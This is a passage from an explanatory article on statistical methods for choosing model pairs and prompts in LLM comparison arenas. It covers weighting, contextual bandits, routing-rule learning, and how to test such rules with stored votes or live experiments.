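The weights reduce precision, so the 1,000 votes in the example are about as precise as 360 votes with an even mix of prompts. If the platform sent only one writing prompt in a thousand to A and B, each of those votes would count a thousand times, and a single unusual user could move A's score. If it sent none, weighting could not make up for the missing votes.

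Each pair therefore needs a minimum probability for every kind of prompt. A platform can ensure this by drawing 10% of pairs at random and choosing the rest by the adaptive rule. No vote can then count more than ten times as much as it would if every pair were random.

A platform that only wants to find the best model for code can compare coding votes without these weights, as long as every coding prompt has the same chance of going to a given pair. That condition no longer holds if the platform uses the prompt's exact wording to choose the pair. Models A and B might get mostly Python questions while C and D get mostly SQL, so the two pairs would be judged on different kinds of coding.

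### How much does seeing the prompt first save?

Statisticians have studied this question for websites, whose visitors arrive at different times of day and from different countries. In *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations*, Russac, Katsimerou and colleagues (2021) tried to identify every new version of a web page that does better than the current one. They compared several degrees of control over which group of visitors sees which version.

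They simulated 3,000 tests, each with two new versions and between two and ten groups of visitors. The last column shows the average number of observations before the method stopped.

| What the experimenter does | Equivalent in an arena | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the group and the version | Orders a prompt type and picks the models | 14,871 |
| Sees the group, then picks a version | Reads the prompt, then picks the models | 15,231 |
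| Picks a version, then sees the group | Picks the models, then sorts the votes by prompt | 15,444 |
| Divides visitors evenly among versions | Draws every pair equally often | 21,586 |

Choosing the version based on earlier results saved 28% of observations, even when the experimenter saw the group only afterwards. Seeing the group first saved another 1.4%, and choosing it saved a further 2.4%. These two smaller savings could be partly chance, but Russac and colleagues also proved that more control never increases the number of observations the best method needs.

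Their formulas show when the extra control matters. Take a test of one new version against the current one, in which group i makes up a share α_i of visitors. The standard deviations of the results for the two versions are σ_0i and σ_1i. When the permitted risk of error is small, the number of observations is proportional to:

- (√Σ α_i σ_0i² + √Σ α_i σ_1i²)² if the experimenter sees the group afterwards;
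- Σ α_i (σ_0i + σ_1i)² if the experimenter sees it first;
- (Σ α_i (σ_0i + σ_1i))² if the experimenter chooses it.

Here are two cases with two equally common groups.

| Standard deviations in the two groups | Sees group afterwards | Sees group first | Chooses group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version 1 and 3, new version 3 and 1 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Current version 1 and 3, new version 1 and 3 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

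In the first case, each version is erratic in a different group. Seeing the group first saves 20%, because the experimenter can take more measurements of whichever version is more erratic there. In the second case, one group is erratic for both versions. Seeing the group first doesn't help, but the experimenter could save 20% by seeking out more visitors from the erratic group.

Votes between similar models fit neither case well. When win rates are between 30% and 70%, the standard deviation of a vote is between 0.46 and 0.50, so the win rate is about equally hard to measure for every combination of pair and prompt.

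Russac and colleagues also replayed a real website experiment with about 14 million observations, treating four parts of the day as groups. Their adaptive methods all reached an estimated error risk of at most 10% before the data ran out, while an even split still had a risk of 67%. The adaptive methods stopped at about the same point whether they used the time of day before each choice, only after it, or not at all.

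#### Separate searches answer a different question

*The Role of Contextual Information in Best Arm Identification* (Kato and Ariu, 2021) studies how to find the option with the best average when contexts arrive at random. In an arena, the context is the prompt. One of the paper's simulations had four options and two equally common contexts.

| Option | Score in context 1 | Score in context 2 | Average |
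|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

A separate search in each context would find that option 1 wins the first and option 2 wins the second. That is useful for routing, but it doesn't show which has the better average. Kato and Ariu's method plans the measurements for both contexts together:

1. See the context.
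2. If some option has too few measurements in that context, measure it.
3. Otherwise, use the results so far to calculate the best division of measurements, and pick the option furthest below its target in that context.
4. Stop when the evidence for one option having the best average passes a threshold.

They proved that this method needs as few measurements as any method can when the permitted risk of error is very small. In the simulation, it was slower at first than a method that ignored the context, because it had twice as many scores to estimate, but it eventually gathered evidence faster. With hundreds of prompt types, an arena could spend a long time in that slower early phase.

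In another case, they assumed that scores and context follow a normal distribution. If context has a correlation of 0.5 with each option's score, the number of measurements needed falls by 25%. But the two options still get equal numbers of measurements, so the whole saving comes from adjusting the results for context. An arena could make the same kind of adjustment after drawing its pairs at random.

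*Best Arm Identification with Contextual Information under a Small Gap* (2022) poses the same problem for a fixed number of measurements. These methods all measure one option at a time, whereas a vote compares two. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses comparisons and accounts for some models costing more to run than others. It assumes that one model beats every other head to head, which was true in the real datasets tested. When the permitted risk of error is very small, its method finds that model at the lowest possible cost.

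### Choosing pairs to learn a routing rule

The closest match to an arena is a contextual dueling bandit, in which an algorithm sees a context, picks two options and learns which one won. Much of the theory is about minimising cumulative regret, the total loss from showing users anything but the best options while the algorithm learns. That goal suits a platform that mainly wants to give its visitors good answers, but an evaluator may accept some poor answers in exchange for a better final result.

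Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, have this second aim. After a fixed number of votes, their method produces a rule that names the best model for each prompt. It works as follows:

1. Draw random pairs for an initial period.
2. When a new prompt arrives, estimate m, the chance that the first model wins on this kind of prompt, for every pair.
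3. Draw a pair with probability proportional to m(1 − m), the variance of its vote.
4. After the last vote, estimate each model's strength on each kind of prompt, correct the estimates for errors in the predictions, and choose the rule that does best.

Suppose a coding prompt arrives and three pairs have estimated win rates of 50%, 80% and 95% on code. Their variances are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.0475, and the platform draws pairs in proportion to these variances, with probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%. The prompt will most likely go to the first pair, for which earlier coding votes show no clear winner.

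Roy and colleagues keep every pair's chance of being chosen above zero by limiting how close an estimated win rate can get to 0% or 100%. With limits of 5% and 95%, the most lopsided pair would still be about a fifth as likely to be chosen as an evenly matched one. The rule therefore differs only moderately from random choice, and hardly at all among closely matched models.

#### The bias correction

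The correction in step 4 works like the one in PULSE, but with the probability of drawing a pair instead of a question. Suppose the platform predicts that A beats B on 60% of coding prompts, but the true figure is 70%. It draws this pair for one coding prompt in ten. The correction for each battle between A and B is

(vote − 0.6) / 0.1,

which is +4 if A wins and −6 if B wins. It is zero when the platform draws another pair. Over all coding prompts, the average is 0.1 × (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6) = 0.1, exactly the error in the prediction. The method then converts these errors into changes in the models' strengths. This matters when Bradley-Terry doesn't fit the votes, because the strengths then only approximate the win rates.

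#### What the guarantee promises

Roy and colleagues measure regret as the average strength lost by using the learned rule instead of the best one. They prove that regret falls in proportion to 1/√T after T votes, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the rule picks a model separately for each of J prompt types, regret is proportional to √(J/T), so twice as many types require twice as many votes for the same regret.

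Random pairs can also achieve a rate of 1/√T after T votes, so the rate alone doesn't show that the adaptive rule is better. The guarantee is far too loose to plan an arena with. For five models with win rates between 10% and 90%, the formula gives a limit of more than 50 million divided by √T. After nine million votes, that is over 17,000 units of strength, and one unit equals 174 Arena points.

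The rule has no advantage for some other goals. Suppose a platform wants to estimate the average of two pairs' win rates, 50% and 90%. If the pairs get shares w₁ and w₂ of the votes, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 0.25/w₁ + 0.09/w₂, where 0.25 and 0.09 are the variances of a single vote on each pair. This sum is 0.68 whether the votes are split equally or in proportion to those variances, and 0.64 if they are split in proportion to the standard deviations.

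Roy and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The rule doesn't account for how many votes a pair already has, so it doesn't favour a pair with 80 votes over an equally even pair with 100. It also never drops a model that has clearly lost on some kind of prompt.

#### Simulations and stored votes

In simulations with three to five models and 1,000 votes, the adaptive rule usually had lower regret than random pairs. Its advantage was largest when Roy and colleagues estimated each pair's win rate separately. The advantage was smaller when they fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all the pairs and used a limited set of prompt types. In that setting, rules from earlier work on bandits sometimes did worse than random pairs.

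They also replayed three collections of stored votes and measured how often the learned rule agreed with users.

| Collection | Votes drawn | Prompt categories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 100 | Known | Adaptive close to 80%, random slightly above chance |
| Chatbot Arena, 33,000 votes | – | Inferred | Adaptive substantially better |
| LMArena, five models | 300 | Inferred | No gain, both close to chance |

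The MT-bench result probably exaggerates what an arena would gain. With six models and eight categories, the method has to estimate 40 relative strengths from 100 votes, which is hard with random pairs. A single ranking for all categories needs only five. These models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so a single ranking might have done well with random pairs too, but the replay didn't test this.

The LMArena result is closer to the situation at the top of a leaderboard. Roy and colleagues suggest that the five models were too similar for broad categories to separate. The category labels may also have been wrong, because they came from a classifier trained on only 80 MT-bench questions. Prompts could therefore still carry useful information about leading models. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which used the full wording of each prompt and far more votes, did find differences between strong models.

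### Choosing which prompts to judge

An evaluator who can't choose which prompts arrive may still be able to decide which ones are worth judging. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Online LLM Picker. Prompts arrive one at a time, every model answers each one, and the evaluator decides whether to get a reference answer to score the models' answers against.

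The method is more likely to request a reference answer when the models' answers differ and it is still unclear which model is best. To estimate how useful a reference answer would be, it treats each model's answer in turn as correct and calculates how much the other models' scores would vary. It multiplies the largest variance by a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 when all models seem equally likely to be best and 0 when one is certain to be best. It also sets a minimum probability, which generally falls over time, so that a low estimate doesn't rule a prompt out. If all the answers are the same, it skips the prompt, since no reference answer could separate the models.

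The method also weights each result by one over the chance of paying, so that the total doesn't depend too much on prompts that divide the models.

Turrin and colleagues tested more than 130 models on ten datasets. Their method needed up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than the best competing method to find the best model reliably. The results were uneven when the goal was a near-best model. For finding a model within 1% of the best score, the reduction ranged from zero on grammar correction to 65% on arithmetic. For finding one within 2.5%, their method needed 20% more answers than the best competing method on one dataset and 28% more on another.

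An arena couldn't use the method directly, because it would have to generate an answer from every model for every prompt. The method also scores all the models at once with one reference answer, while a vote compares only two.

But an arena could borrow the idea of choosing which prompts to judge, which would give it some control over the mix of prompts as well as the pair. Arena has been turning 10% of direct chats into battles. If it raised that to 50% for SQL questions, it would get about five times as many SQL battles from direct chats without asking anyone to write one. For the overall ranking, it would then have to divide each vote by the chance that its chat became a battle. People who ask SQL questions would also be interrupted five times as often, and some might stop voting.

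### What these methods leave out

All of these methods simplify what happens in an arena.

| Work | One measurement gives | New and retired models | Changing prompts | Voters who disagree | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kato and Ariu | One option's score | Left out | Left out | Random noise only | No comparisons |
| Russac and colleagues | One option's score | Left out | Left out | Random noise only | No comparisons |
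| Roy and colleagues | The winner of a pair | Left out | Left out | Random noise only | Left out |
| Turrin and colleagues | Every model's score | Left out | Not tested | Left out | Equal scores possible |

New models are a practical difficulty for Roy and colleagues' method. In their simulations, roughly the first 4K² battles used random pairs, where K is the number of models. For 100 models, that is 40,000 battles, or about three days of Text Arena's votes. Each new model would need its own period of random pairing, during which the platform would not know how strong it is on any kind of prompt.

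When prompts or tastes change, old votes can become a poor guide to which pairs to draw. If one model in a pair won most of the coding votes in January, the platform will give that pair few coding prompts in June and may be slow to notice that users now prefer the other model. The minimum probability helps here too, because it keeps some new votes coming in.

Treating disagreement as noise hides differences between groups of users. Beginners and professional programmers may want different answers to the same coding question, so the best model for code could depend on who is asking. A platform that knew the type of user could include it in x, but would then have fewer votes for each combination.

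The rule would oversample pairs that often tie, because m(1 − m) overstates their variance. If users choose each model 40% of the time and call the rest ties, which count as half wins, the average result is 50% and the formula gives a variance of 0.25. The true variance is 0.20.

### Why stored votes can't fully test a new rule

A stored battle records one user's vote on one pair of models. If a new rule would have chosen a different pair for that prompt, the vote needed to test the rule doesn't exist. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) faced this problem with an LMArena release of 135,634 votes on 53 models. It kept only 16 of the models so that each pair would have enough votes. It also merged 126 language labels into five groups.

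Roy and colleagues worked around the missing votes by treating all prompts in a category as interchangeable. In their replay, they drew a category, used the rule to pick a pair, and looked for a stored vote that matched both. If there was none, they discarded the category and drew again.

Discarding draws with no logged vote can change the mix of prompts. Suppose coding and writing prompts are equally common, but the log has coding votes on every pair and writing votes on only half the pairs. If the rule picks pairs at random, the replay keeps every coding draw and half the writing draws, so two-thirds of the prompts in the test will be about code. A rule that picks other pairs will be tested on a different mix, which makes the two rules hard to compare.

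If a platform drew every pair at random, a researcher can replay its log without bias by going through the real battles in order and keeping only those in which the new rule would have chosen the same pair. But 100 models make 4,950 possible pairs, so only about one battle in 4,950 would match, and a log of nine million would leave about 1,800. Arena's log would also need corrections because Arena gave extra battles to new and leading models, and it hasn't published how much it adjusted the sampling.

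Simulated votes avoid the shortage, but they follow whatever pattern the researcher builds in. A simulation in which models have stable strengths on each kind of prompt will favour a rule designed to find them.

Even a complete log wouldn't show how users would react to the new rule. They might wait longer, vote less often, or leave after being shown two weak models. People who came back might also send different prompts.

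### What a live test would need

A platform could answer these questions by assigning visitors at random to the old rule or the new one. It should assign visitors instead of single battles, to see whether one group votes less or stops coming back. Both groups should take part over the same dates, so that any change in prompts or tastes affects them equally. The new rule should learn only from its own group's votes, or the test won't show how quickly it learns.

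For every battle, the platform would have to record:

- the prompt and the category assigned to it, using a classifier that stays the same throughout the test;
- the probability of drawing the pair for that prompt;
- the vote, including ties and battles that end without one;
- how long the user waited for the answers.

At the end, the platform would compute a ranking from each group's votes. To judge which ranking is better, it would need separate votes, which it could collect from a third group of visitors who see random pairs. Only votes on pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders would help it decide.

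If these disputed pairs are typically 20 points apart, about 3,200 votes on them would give a 90% chance of detecting which ranking is right more often. If only one random battle in twenty involves a disputed pair, the third group would have to cast 64,000 votes, or about five days of Text Arena's total. If the platform instead waited until both rankings were final and then showed the third group only disputed pairs, it would need just 3,200 votes, or about six hours of traffic. Testing a routing rule for code would require 3,200 such votes on coding prompts alone.
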